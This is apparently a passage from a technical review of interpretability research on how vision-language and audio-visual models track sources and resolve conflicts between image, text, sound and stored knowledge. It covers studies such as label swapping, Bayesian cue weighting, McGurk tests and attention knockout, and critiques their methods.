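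Selectivity fell after the swap but stayed above zero, because the models could also recognise an image by its content. Image and text tokens already differ when they enter the language model. The average cosine similarity was 0.21 between two tokens from the same kind of input and 0.02 between an image token and a text token. A linear probe could separate the two kinds perfectly.

Almost all of the loss in accuracy was on the caption, where accuracy fell to near chance, and below chance for InternVL3. Accuracy on the image remained high in every condition. This is probably because nothing else in the prompt resembles an image, whereas a caption without its label is one of several pieces of text, including the question.

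Another test on Qwen2.5-VL-32B supports this explanation. When the researchers called the same text "text" instead of "caption", changing the labels had little effect. When they called it a "document", the model again depended heavily on the label. Qwen seems to apply the word "text" to any text in the prompt, but it treats a short sentence as a caption or a document only if something marks it as one.

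The models can also use arbitrary labels. When Hua and colleagues introduced the image as "Dax" and the caption as "Wug", Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B retrieved the right content nearly every time. This resembles the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found for names and countries.

The labels also affect the activations of the content they introduce. Hua and colleagues ran the models with the labels and saved the activations of the image and caption tokens. They then removed the labels and inserted the saved activations. In Gemma and Qwen, selectivity for captions rose from near chance to about 0.6, so the caption tokens themselves must have carried a good part of the information about their source.

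Finally, they trained vectors that, when added to the tokens, made the model report the wrong input. Adding them to Qwen's markers in its early and middle layers pushed selectivity close to −1, a much stronger effect than swapping the markers. This confirms that the markers can control the answer. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally keeps track of sources, because the trained vectors may work through routes that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

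### Perceiving a conflict or following an instruction

In these experiments, the question specified which input to report. A wrong answer could mean that the caption had altered how the model represented the image, or that the model represented both inputs correctly but failed to apply the word "image" to the right part of the prompt. The comparison with a single input can't separate these explanations, because a model given only one input doesn't have to select between inputs. Router heads are also what one would expect in a network carrying out an instruction.

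Errors of this kind can still reveal interference. In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and they slow down because they can't ignore the word. But nobody concludes from this that the ink looks different to them. Bizley and colleagues drew this distinction between perception and decision.

Leaving out the instruction only partly solves the problem. If the question is "What colour is the cup?", the model has to infer which source the user wants it to trust. The text might be a correction, or it might describe the cup before someone painted it. A model that follows the text may be making a reasonable guess about what the user wants rather than failing to use the image.

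A better test would put the false text before the image and measure whether the image tokens for the blue cup move toward red. It could use the colour directions that Song and colleagues estimated. An instruction to report one input couldn't easily explain a shift toward red in those tokens.

### Whether confidence sets the weights

When a question doesn't say whether to use the image or the text, a model's answers can be compared with the human standard, in which the more reliable cue gets more weight. In *When Modalities Conflict*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how hard it was to identify a shape's colour from the image and from the text. In the image, they made the shape smaller, partly hid it or surrounded it with others. In the text, they either stated the colour outright or gave a clue, such as that the square was the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

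They measured a model's uncertainty about each input on its own by the entropy of its answer, which is low when one answer gets nearly all the probability. With $H_t$ for the text and $H_v$ for the image, the relative uncertainty is

$$\Delta H = \frac{2(H_t - H_v)}{H_t + H_v}$$

If $H_t = 0.5$ and $H_v = 1.5$, then $\Delta H = -1$, so the text is much easier for the model than the image. All six models tested, from the LLaVA and Qwen-VL families, became steadily less likely to follow the text as $\Delta H$ rose.

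The models differed in the relative difficulty at which they were equally likely to follow the image or the text. For the Qwen models this balance point was below zero, meaning the text had to be clearly easier than the image for them to follow it half the time. For the LLaVA models it was near zero or above. Separating this preference from difficulty can change how models rank. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often overall than Qwen2.5-VL, mainly because it found more of the images easy, but Qwen2.5-VL preferred images more strongly when the two inputs were equally difficult.

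Zhang and colleagues also used the logit lens to see which answer led at each layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the lead switched between the image's answer and the text's answer an average of 1.43 times near the balance point and 0.71 times elsewhere. Two nearly equal scores will often change places even if each changes only slightly from layer to layer, so the switching may not be a sign of hesitation, as they describe it.

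A smooth curve doesn't prove that the model blends its inputs. A model that always followed its more confident input would also follow the text less often as the text became harder. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tried to tell these strategies apart in four small open models. They blurred images and replaced words in passages at random, then measured how strongly each model preferred the text's answer to the image's:

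$$s = \log \frac{P(\text{text's answer})}{P(\text{image's answer})}$$

If the text and the image are independent sources of evidence about the answer, Bayes' rule implies that their contributions to $s$ add up. Barua and colleagues allowed each contribution its own weight:

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

The term $\pi_0$ is the model's preference when it sees only the question, and $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the changes that the text and the image each produce on their own. Both weights would equal 1 for an ideal observer.

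Suppose that $\pi_0 = 0$, that the text alone gives $e_T = 3$ (odds of about 20 to 1 for its answer), and that the image alone gives $e_V = -2$ (about 7 to 1 for the other answer). A model that follows only the stronger input gives the text's answer a probability of 95%. If the model instead adds the two values with equal weights of 1, the sum is 1 and the probability is 73%. If it lowers the text's weight to 0.6 and keeps the image's at 1, the sum is −0.2 and the image's answer becomes slightly more likely.

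The researchers fitted the weights on examples where at most one input was degraded and tested them on new examples where both were degraded. The table gives the share of the variation in $s$ that each rule explained ($R^2$), averaged over three datasets. The last column gives the range of $\beta_T/\beta_V$ across those datasets.

| Model | More confident input only | Sum, weights of 1 | Sum, fitted weights | Weight on text relative to image |
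|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.06 to 1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.96 to 1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.56 to 0.65 |

Barua and colleagues take the wide gap between the first and third columns as evidence of blending, but the third column's rule has two fitted parameters and the first column's has none. The first two columns are a fairer comparison because neither involves fitting, and there the advantage of adding is small in three of the four models. A version of the first rule with fitted weights would have been a better comparison for the third column. Still, the fitted weights also predicted the effects of blacking out parts of the image and making the passage less relevant, almost as well as weights fitted to those changes directly. This suggests that the additive rule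 describes at least part of how these models work.

It also offers an explanation for the apparent preference for text. In undamaged examples, the text provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, because the passage stated its answer while the model had to work out the image's answer from pixels. Qwen3.5-4B gave images more weight on all three datasets, yet it favored the text on photographs of real-world scenes, where the text's advantage was largest. It favored the image on scanned documents, where that advantage was smallest. A model can therefore follow the text most of the time without being biased toward it.

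This rule does not capture how people reduce the influence of one cue on the other when the two seem to have different causes, as in the experiments by Körding and colleagues. Barua and colleagues added a term proportional to $e_T e_V$ to let the effect of each input depend on the other, but it improved $R^2$ by at most 0.001. The models apparently kept adding up the evidence however strongly the inputs disagreed. However, such a dependence could take other forms, and the test did not include anything like gradually separating a flash and a tone.

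Estimates of quantities allow a more direct comparison with the 1/variance rule. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, had nine models judge lengths, positions and distances from an image, a text version or both. When the researchers blurred the image in the length task, many models gave it less weight, as they should. In a maze task, GPT-5 Mini could work out the distance almost perfectly from the text, but when given both, the much less accurate image still affected its answer. Llama-4 Maverick, by contrast, made smaller errors than the best weighted average of its two separate estimates would have produced, so it must combine the inputs in some way other than averaging those estimates.

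In this setup both inputs described the same quantity, so they disagreed only because of the model's own errors. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) also varied the marker position that each input indicated. In all six models, the weight on the image rose when an ideal observer would have given it more weight. The average weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.49, against ideal values of 0.15 to 0.54, so at least one model effectively ignored the image. The two models that fell furthest below the ideal, Idefics3-8B and Phi-4-multimodal, were also the worst at reading the ruler.

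Confidence therefore does affect the weights, as it does in people, but the models add biases of their own.

### When the image contradicts stored knowledge

An image can conflict with what a model learned in training, even without a caption. A picture of a blue strawberry, for example, contradicts knowledge about strawberries that is in the model's weights rather than in its input. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied such conflicts in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B, using pictures of odd scenes and sentences for the models to complete. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the sentence breaks off just before naming what the wolf is howling at.

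Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, the probability of "moon" fell to 17% and that of "sun" rose to 26%. Across 436 examples chosen because LLaVA-NeXT favoured the usual answer without a picture, it favoured that answer only 27% of the time with one.

Ortu and colleagues used the logit lens to check which answer each component favoured. Attention mostly favoured the answer that matched the image. The feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately and seem to store many facts, mostly favoured the usual answer. The researchers then picked the 20 heads that most strongly favoured each answer, nearly all of them in the last layers. The heads that favoured the image directed 61% of their attention to image tokens, compared with 29% for the heads that favoured the usual answer.

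Strengthening one group of heads' attention and weakening the other's raised the share of usual answers in LLaVA-NeXT to 74% or lowered it to 16%, depending on which group was strengthened. In Gemma3, the share rose to as much as 83%. Doing the same to 100 random heads had little effect. The heads that favor the image-based answer also seem to be specific to conflicts, since weakening their attention to the image didn't affect accuracy on ordinary questions about which objects a picture contains. Blanking out the image regions these heads attended to most restored the usual answer in LLaVA-NeXT, often after only 10% to 30% of the patches were removed.

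Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed models 469 pictures of recoloured objects and asked what colour each object was in the picture and what colour it usually is. The models answered the first question well. The second question included an instruction to ignore the picture, but the picture still badly disrupted their answers.

The researchers looked for attention heads that carried the difference between the two questions. They selected between 2.5% and 4.8% of each model's heads, mostly in the second half of the network, and then removed the ones that promoted the requested answer. For this step they used only pictures about which the model had answered both questions correctly.

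| Model | Usual colour correct, normal picture | Usual colour correct, recoloured picture | Answers about usual colour that changed | Answers about the picture that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 95.1% | 17.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.7% | 55.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 94.7% | 21.7% | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 91.7% | 32.4% | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 93.0% | 44.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% |

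When a model was asked for an object's usual colour, removing these heads usually made it give the colour in the picture instead. Removing them rarely had the opposite effect. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to use knowledge instead. Some of these heads write the answer's colour directly into the activations, while others earlier in the network control which information reaches those heads. A test on odd scenes with many possible answers identified most of the same heads, but it used only 17 to 33 pictures per model.

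The objection about instructions applies here too. Lietzow and colleagues compared two runs with the same picture but different questions, so the heads they found may carry the instruction to use general knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Without that instruction, the model would naturally describe the picture. When they instead changed the picture and kept the question the same, removing the heads they found this way changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the answers about the picture. Those answers were still harder to change than answers from general knowledge, but by a smaller margin in some models. The researchers acknowledge that their results may partly reflect how models handle the two questions.

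Models sometimes answer from prior knowledge even when the question is about the picture. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, examined such errors in ten VLMs with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using recoloured objects such as a blue banana. InternVL2-8B favoured the image's colour over the usual one in 58% of cases, while LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL-72B each did so in 96%. A model that answers "yellow" might have failed to register the blue, or it might have registered the blue and then discarded it.

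They compared each model's activations for the blue banana with its activations for a yellow one. The difference was about as large when the model answered "yellow" as when it answered "blue", and the difference predicted the answer hardly better than chance. Linear probes could also decode the colour from early layers about equally well in both cases. This is good evidence that the colour reached the language model, but it doesn't show that the colour was in a form the rest of the network could use.

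Two of the other findings in Nooralahzadeh and colleagues are less informative than they sound. Across seven models, the final score of the image's colour minus that of the usual colour correlated with success at 0.85, but they counted an answer as a success if the image's colour had the higher final score, so a strong correlation was almost inevitable. They also replaced the activations at every token with those from the yellow banana, after which 60% to 84% of the answers changed to the usual colour. Replacing only the activations at the image tokens worked nearly as well in most models. This in effect gives the model a different picture partway through, and "yellow" is then the right answer. The result shows that the image tokens still supplied the colour at that depth, but not how the model chooses between the image's colour and its knowledge of the usual one.

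When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues replaced only the last token's activations, almost nothing changed, whereas Lietzow and colleagues found large effects at the last token. The depth of the edits probably explains the difference. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues edited layers around the point where the image's answer begins to overtake the usual one, and much of the colour information may not have reached the last token by then. Lietzow and colleagues found their effects mainly in later layers.

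In these colour tests, models usually followed the image when the question was about the picture. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* likewise found that models reported the false colour on 64% to 79% of clear images. When counting, models can instead rely on memorised facts, as they often did in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. Perhaps a blue banana is stronger evidence than an extra leg on an animal, which is easy to miss. That would fit the additive rule, with stored knowledge as the starting preference $\pi_0$. But Barua and colleagues didn't vary $\pi_0$ separately from the evidence, so the idea still needs a direct test.

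Attempts to correct the errors have had modest success. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points in three models, either by adding the average difference between recoloured and normal pictures to the activations or by adjusting selected SAE features. The largest gain was 11 more correct answers out of 293. The edits worked best in early layers and did almost nothing at the layer where the image's answer overtakes the usual one. This is odd if the models already represented the colour strongly enough, because the early edits work by strengthening it.

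## How audio-visual models combine sight and sound

A model given audio of a voice and video of a moving mouth could use their shared timing to treat them as signals from one event. Some speech recognisers blend the two signals when they conflict. Audio-visual language models, which describe whole scenes, more often describe the visible content and leave out the sound.

### The McGurk effect in speech recognisers

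Grasse and Tata (2024), in *Artificial Neural Networks Trained on Noisy Speech Exhibit the McGurk Effect*, asked what leads a network to blend sight and sound. They paired the sound of one real word with video of another, such as "mail" played over a video of someone saying "deal", for which the blend is "nail". They then checked whether the network's internal vectors for the clip were closest to those for the heard word, the seen word or the blend.

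Grasse and Tata compared versions of three networks trained on clean speech with versions trained on speech in background noise. The networks were Deep AVSR, AV-HuBERT and a small one of their own. After noisy training, the vectors in all three matched both the blended word and the seen word more often. This makes sense because clear sound usually identifies the word by itself, so a network trained on it gains little by learning from the lips. In their own network, the effect grew until the noise was 5 decibels louder than the speech. But at 10 decibels louder, the network followed only the sound, and they can't say why.

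The networks blended less often than 14 people who took the same test, but the human result is hard to interpret. These people chose the "blended" word 74% of the time even when they heard the words with a blank screen, so they often heard "nail" without seeing the lips. *The McGurk Illusion* proposes that the effect is a default mechanism of the auditory system, which would make it a poor measure of how people combine the senses.

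Later studies compared AV-HuBERT, a model Meta developed, with people. The model extracts features separately from the sound and from video of the mouth, then combines them in 24 transformer layers. Portillo López gave it 25 clips of Spanish speakers in which the sound was "ba" but the lips formed "ga", and showed each of 44 people one clip.

| Answer | AV-HuBERT | People |
|---|---|---|
| "da" (blend) | 68% | 48% |
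| "ba" (sound) | 32% | 32% |
| "ga" (lips) | 0% | 14% |
| "pa" | 0% | 7% |

Portillo López concludes that the model resists the influence of lip movements about as much as people do but fuses sight and sound too rigidly. The samples are too small to establish either point. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about −3 to 44 percentage points for the difference in "da" answers. The test also compared one model with 44 individuals, so some of the variety in the human answers may reflect differences between people.

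Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A deep neural network model of audiovisual speech recognition*, addressed this by making 100 variants of AV-HuBERT, each with small random changes to its early layers. They compared the variants with 100 people on clips of eight speakers. The variants' responses were something other than "ba" 59% of the time, compared with 56% for people. The responses were about equally varied, with 18 different opening sounds from the variants and 17 from people. But the variants differed less from one another than people did, with individual rates ranging from 38% to 85%, compared with 0% to 100% for people.

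The averages are similar, but the model's answers differed from people's. People gave "da" or a similar fused syllable 41% of the time, but the variants did so only 21% of the time. Another 30% of the variants' answers, such as "ah", had no opening consonant, compared with 3% of people's. The variants also answered this way for 58% of the silent "ga" videos, so many such answers probably came from following the lips instead of blending the two inputs.

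The fused answers are stronger evidence of blending. The variants gave fused answers 0.2% of the time when given only the sound, 6% when given only the video, and 21% when given both. A model that picked one input on each trial would have given them at most 6% of the time.

*How do artificial neural networks (ANNs) respond to audiovisual illusions* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test that allowed only "ba", "da" and "ga" as answers. AV-HuBERT chose "da" 34% of the time, and people chose it 46% of the time. Across the three studies, the model fused more often than people in one and less often in two, so its rate depends heavily on the recordings and the scoring. It blended sight and sound in all three, and Grasse and Tata found blending directly in the networks' internal vectors. These results are good evidence of a merged representation, at least for syllables and short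 words.

### Sounds that a model encodes but doesn't report

Audio-visual language models face a broader task, because the sounds in a scene may come from things outside the picture. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* with 500 short clips. Half kept their own soundtracks, and the rest had soundtracks from other clips, chosen to be as unrelated to the picture as possible. One of these showed a bird on a wire while a man talked over running water.

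Qwen2.5-Omni 3B described what it saw and heard in each clip. Another language model then scored how faithfully each description reported the sounds, and its scores agreed well with people's (a correlation of 0.82). The average score was 60% for the original clips and 23% for the swapped clips, in which the sound and picture no longer matched. The model must therefore have inferred some of the sounds in the original clips from the picture.

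Selvakumar and colleagues used the logit lens to check whether the model had registered the missing sounds. At every layer, they found the word that each audio token most resembled. In the last five layers, for many tokens, that word named something making a sound, such as "drill", "horse" or "keyboard", sometimes in Chinese. These words covered 61.4% of the sounds that people had described.

Two other models showed the same gap on swapped clips. MiniCPM-o 2.6's internal words captured 75.4% of the sounds, while its descriptions scored 22.1%. The figures for VideoLLaMA 2.1 were 59.9% and 34.1%.

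The two scores aren't directly comparable. A description loses points for inventing a sound, whereas the internal score measures only how many of the real sounds appear among the words. A ten-second clip gives Qwen2.5-Omni about 250 audio tokens, and each is another chance to produce a correct word. The gap between 61% and 23% therefore overstates how much information about the sounds was present in the model but missing from its descriptions. But Selvakumar and colleagues found clips in which the description left out a sound even though the audio tokens had produced a word for it.

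An, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say*, found a similar gap in the models' answers to questions. They had each model first describe the input it used less well, such as the sound, and then answer using both the original input and the description. Performance rose by 7.29% across seven models. The models could evidently extract information that they failed to use when answering directly, although some of the gain may come from the extra computation involved in writing a description.

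### Why blocking vision brings back the sound

Selvakumar and colleagues next used attention knockout, which cuts the path between chosen tokens. In each layer, token $t$ draws on token $s$ with a weight of

$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d} + M_{ts})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + M_{tj})}$$

where $q_t$ is the query of token $t$, $k_s$ is the key of token $s$, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. $M_{ts}$ is normally zero for earlier tokens. Setting it to $-\infty$ makes the weight zero, so nothing passes directly from $s$ to $t$ in that layer.

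The researchers asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe what it heard. As it wrote, they blocked its access to either the audio tokens or the video tokens in nine neighbouring layers at a time. On swapped clips, blocking the audio in the last layers cut the score for sounds by up to half, while blocking the video there raised it by about half. Blocking the video also helped VideoLLaMA 2.1 a great deal and MiniCPM-o 2.6 somewhat less.

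Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that vision actively suppresses sound in these layers, but ordinary competition between words would have the same effect. Suppose the sound adds 4 points to the score of "siren" and the picture adds 6 to the score of "engine". If these are the only two candidates, "siren" gets a probability of 12%. Without the picture's 6 points, it gets 98%, even though the sound adds the same 4 points in both cases.

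Either way, the sound must have remained available separately from the picture until late in the network, or blocking the picture couldn't have restored it. This fits loose coupling better than a merged representation.

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, seem to contradict this result. They gave the same model multiple-choice questions about people speaking in videos. When they blocked all the text tokens in the last five layers from drawing on the audio and video tokens, accuracy barely changed, from 42.2% to 42.5%. The model had already moved the information needed to answer into the question's tokens, mostly in the middle layers.

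The tasks probably explain the difference. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers, so its tokens can gather the relevant information before the model responds. An instruction to describe the sounds specifies much less, so the model may need to return to the audio and video as it writes. Selvakumar and colleagues also blocked more layers at once.

Suharitdamrong and colleagues also explain why attention weights alone can mislead. In layer 31, the model's attention to the video rose sharply, but most of it went to a few tokens with unusually large activations. Such tokens attract attention without supplying useful information.

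Their study also contains some of the best evidence that an audio-visual language model binds a voice to a person. One question was what the man in the blue shirt says just before he puts on a red jacket. For questions like this, blocking the exchange between audio and video tokens in the early to middle layers clearly reduced the model's confidence in the right answer. Blocking it made little difference when the picture was enough to answer the question. However, the test included only questions that the model had answered correctly, and the model often failed, with an accuracy of 42% on questions with four options.

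### What the vision-language base model would have written

The preference for vision may arise because developers often start with a model that already handles images and then add sound. Selvakumar and colleagues therefore compared Qwen2.5-Omni with Qwen2.5-VL, which they treat as its vision-language base. They gave Qwen2.5-VL the video without sound and the words Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far, then checked how highly it ranked Qwen2.5-Omni's next word.

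For words about sounds, the word Qwen2.5-Omni produced was also Qwen2.5-VL's top prediction 66% of the time and among its top three 85% of the time. In one swapped clip, the picture showed a helicopter over a city while the soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct", in words that Qwen2.5-VL also predicted. It also correctly mentioned the child, in words that differed from Qwen2.5-VL's predictions.

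InternOmni, whose developers built it directly on the vision-language model InternVL, gave similar results. InternVL's first choice matched 71% of its words about sounds.

This supports the idea that training with sound changed the models too little, but the percentages exaggerate the effect. Half of the clips had their original soundtracks, and for those it is reasonable to predict barking from a picture of a dog. Qwen2.5-VL also received text leading up to the sound, which narrowed down the next word. Separate figures for the swapped clips would be more informative.

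### Which input each word draws on

Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, measured the contribution of each input to individual words. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. This score depends on what the network has read from earlier tokens through attention. Cascone and colleagues held the attention weights and a few other quantities at the values they had when the model wrote the word. They could then trace the score backward and split it into parts:

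$$\ell = C_V + C_A + C_Q + C_G + C_K + E$$

The first four parts are what the model read from the video tokens ($C_V$), the audio tokens ($C_A$), the prompt ($C_Q$) and the text it had already generated ($C_G$). $C_K$ covers the tokens before the video and audio begin, along with constants built into the network. $E$ comes directly from the token at which the model makes its prediction. The parts add up to the score, apart from rounding errors that averaged 0.11%.

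Other splits could also add up exactly, because the method needs a rule for dividing the result when two quantities multiply each other inside the network. Cascone and colleagues tried five versions of their rule. The sizes of the parts changed, but video contributed more than audio in all five.

Researchers applied the method to nine open models describing 300 videos. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, video tokens supplied 41% of the score for words that name the source of a sound, such as "baby", and audio tokens supplied 5%. For words that name the sound itself, such as "crying", video supplied 26% and audio 9%. All nine models relied more on audio for words that name sounds than for words that name their sources, though video still contributed more than audio overall.

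Cascone and colleagues then swapped the soundtracks within 25 pairs of clips to make 50 mismatched clips. The table shows what contributed to the scores of words for the heard event, in logit points, and how many descriptions mentioned each event.

| Model | From video | From audio | Seen event only | Heard event only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 0.00 | 5.90 | 19 | 2 | 26 | 3 |
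| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.09 | 5.04 | 21 | 3 | 23 | 3 |
| Audio-Visual Flamingo | −0.17 | 5.94 | 14 | 3 | 27 | 4 |
| Ola-7B | −0.04 | 4.46 | 13 | 17 | 10 | 6 |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | −0.49 | 7.65 | 28 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 10.40 | 16.94 | 31 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Too few words | Too few words | 35 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 4B | Too few words | Too few words | 39 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
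| video-SALMONN 2 Pro 8B | Too few words | Too few words | 39 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

In the six models with enough words to analyse, the words for the heard event depended mainly on audio, and in five of them video contributed almost nothing. When these models mention a siren that isn't in the picture, they are using the soundtrack. But the scores cover only the sounds that a model mentioned, and the last three models in the table hardly ever mentioned one.

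In Cascone and colleagues' test, 28 of Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's 50 descriptions (56%) included the heard event, compared with the 23% that Selvakumar and colleagues found. The higher figure may partly reflect the test's design. Cascone and colleagues counted any matching word as a mention and didn't deduct points for invented sounds. They also used clips with one clear event each and asked the model to describe the scene and its sounds together.

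By the later layers, each token has drawn on many earlier ones, so an audio token may contain information from the video frames before it. Information the model reads from an audio token therefore didn't necessarily come from the soundtrack. Generated text can also pass information on. In "a baby is crying loudly", "loudly" may get most of its score from "crying", which itself depended on the sound. Cascone and colleagues trace a score only to the token from which the model last read the information, which may not be where the information originated.

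The swapped clips partly solve this problem, because information about a siren that is absent from the picture must have come from the soundtrack. The near-zero contribution from video also suggests that little information about the siren had reached the video tokens, which is further evidence against a fully merged representation of the scene.

Another experiment shows that removing an input can understate how much a model uses it. Cascone and colleagues replaced the soundtrack with silence but kept the model's original description. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the audio's contribution to words naming a sound's source fell by 0.66 points, but the video's rose by 0.69, so the total score hardly changed. The model had been using the audio and relied more on the video when the audio was gone. The same may have happened when Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the audio on clips with their original soundtracks,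 which lowered the score for sounds by only about 10%. They took the small drop as a sign that the model had been inferring the sounds from the picture all along.

### Muted instruments and mismatched soundtracks

In *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can detect that a visible object is silent. They took videos of several instruments playing together, muted one instrument and asked whether its sound was present. The prompt included a warning that some of the sound was missing. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B correctly answered "no" to 9.6% of the 73 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 28.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68.5%.

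The correct answer was always "no", so a general tendency to say "yes" would also produce low scores. Questions about instruments that were still audible would have helped to separate this tendency from a reliance on vision. It is also hard to hear that one instrument is missing from an ensemble.

Their second test avoids both problems. They replaced the soundtracks of 20 videos with wind, birdsong, rain, thunder or an electric drill, and asked the models to describe what they saw and heard. On a scale from 0 to 5, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 4.32 for the picture but only 1.02 for the sound. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model, scored 4.66 and 2.83. It was better at reporting the mismatched sounds, but it still described the picture much more accurately.

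Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, studied where VideoLLaMA 2-7B-AV goes wrong in handling such conflicts. Using the logit lens, they found that the model's leading answer stopped changing around layer 25.5, near the end of the network. They also disabled attention heads one at a time and found 21 heads, in layers 15 to 18, that seemed to help with conflicts. They suggest that the model detects the conflict in these layers and then overrides it with an answer it already favours.

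The evidence for this sequence is weak. The researchers tested each head on 100 clips and treated a change of one percentage point as enough to qualify, so a single clip could decide whether a head was included. They also counted any answer other than exactly "yes" or "no" as a failure, so some heads may only have helped the model answer in the right format. Sudheer and colleagues acknowledge that the link between these heads and how late the answer settles is only correlational.

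### Whether synchronised training explains the difference

The models seem to handle conflicts between sight and sound in three ways. Speech recognisers can fuse the two into something that neither input contained, some audio-visual language models report both events, and others mention only the visible one. The responses vary partly because the conflicts are of different kinds. A "ba" sound and a mouth forming "ga" occur together and could easily be one syllable, so it is reasonable to fuse them, as people do when two cues seem to share a cause. A siren and a picture of someone walking a dog have different causes, so a good description should mention both without fusing them, and leaving out the siren is a mistake.

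Training on synchronised speech could explain why recognisers learn to fuse sound and video. Deep AVSR and a small network built by Grasse and Tata learned only from matching sound and video, yet both blended mismatched words, so synchronised examples can be enough for fusion. But Grasse and Tata's results also show that the amount of fusion depends on noise. By contrast, AV-HuBERT's training replaced some stretches of video with footage from other clips, and the network had to detect the mismatch.

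Sudheer and colleagues tested synchronisation more directly in a language model. They fine-tuned three versions of VideoLLaMA 2-7B-AV and asked them yes-or-no questions about the sights and sounds in videos. In one version, the audio tokens followed all the video tokens. In another, each audio token sat next to the video frame from the same moment and carried the same time label. For the third, they also randomly removed one input during training.

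| Version | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Audio after video | 49.8% | 56% |
| Audio beside matching video | 49.0% | 48% |
| Same, with one input sometimes removed | 50.2% | 35% |

All three versions performed at chance and differed only in how often they answered "yes" or "no". Qwen2.5-Omni also receives sound and video in alternating chunks with time labels, yet it still relies more on vision than on sound. So giving a language model synchronised inputs doesn't ensure that it uses the match between them. But Sudheer and colleagues further trained only one model, which was already near chance (51.7%) at judging whether a sound and a video matched, so their result can't rule out a benefit from synchronised training at an earlier stage or on a larger scale.

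The prediction task may matter more. In speech recognition, lips and voice both help identify the same word, and the lips become more useful when the sound is noisy. In scene description, the picture often makes the sound easy to guess, so a model can do well on ordinary videos while using little of the audio. Selvakumar and colleagues recommend training on clips whose sounds can't be guessed from the picture, which would remove this shortcut.

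In a related approach, Ye and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Omni-3B when its written reasoning about the sound resembled that of a model that received only the audio. Its accuracy on questions about musical performances rose from 55% to 79%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 70%, so most of the gain came from training on this kind of question, but the extra nine points suggest that developers can improve a model's use of sound without changing its basic design.

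A model that makes better use of the soundtrack may still fail to link it to what it sees. People tend to match the made-up word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a pointed one. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026) played such words to three open models that accept sound and images, and all three failed to match them to shapes. Qwen3-Omni chose the pointed shape 80% of the time, whatever it heard. But when the models rated the shapes without any sound, their ratings were very close to people's. The researchers attribute the failure to the models' weak judgements of the sounds.

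Giving both kinds of model the same clips would be the most direct way to separate the effects of training from those of the kind of conflict. None of these studies tested an audio-visual language model on McGurk syllables. If such a model reported "da" when the voice and lips disagreed but still ignored an off-screen siren, the kind of conflict would explain much of the difference. If its answer matched the lips or the voice instead, training would be the more likely explanation.

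## What weak binding means for robustness and generalization

A model that infers the sound from the picture will do well on ordinary videos and fail when the soundtrack doesn't match. It lacks robustness, the ability to stay correct when the input changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as added noise or a misleading label. The usual cause is shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works on its training data but isn't the one its developers intended. One possible result is misgeneralization, in which the model stays competent in a new setting but follows the wrong rule. Suppose every square in the training images is red. When asked to find a square among blue squares and red circles, the model might skilfully pick out a red circle.

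Weak binding could cause all of these failures, but few studies have tested the connection. Editing position IDs changes which object a VLM describes. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) traced a failure to generalize to the way a model binds. For the failures involving written words, false premises and safety training, the link to binding is inferred from how models behave.

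### Written words that override the object

In 2021, OpenAI researchers described CLIP's multimodal neurons and found that written words could make the model misclassify images. When they put a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as an iPod.

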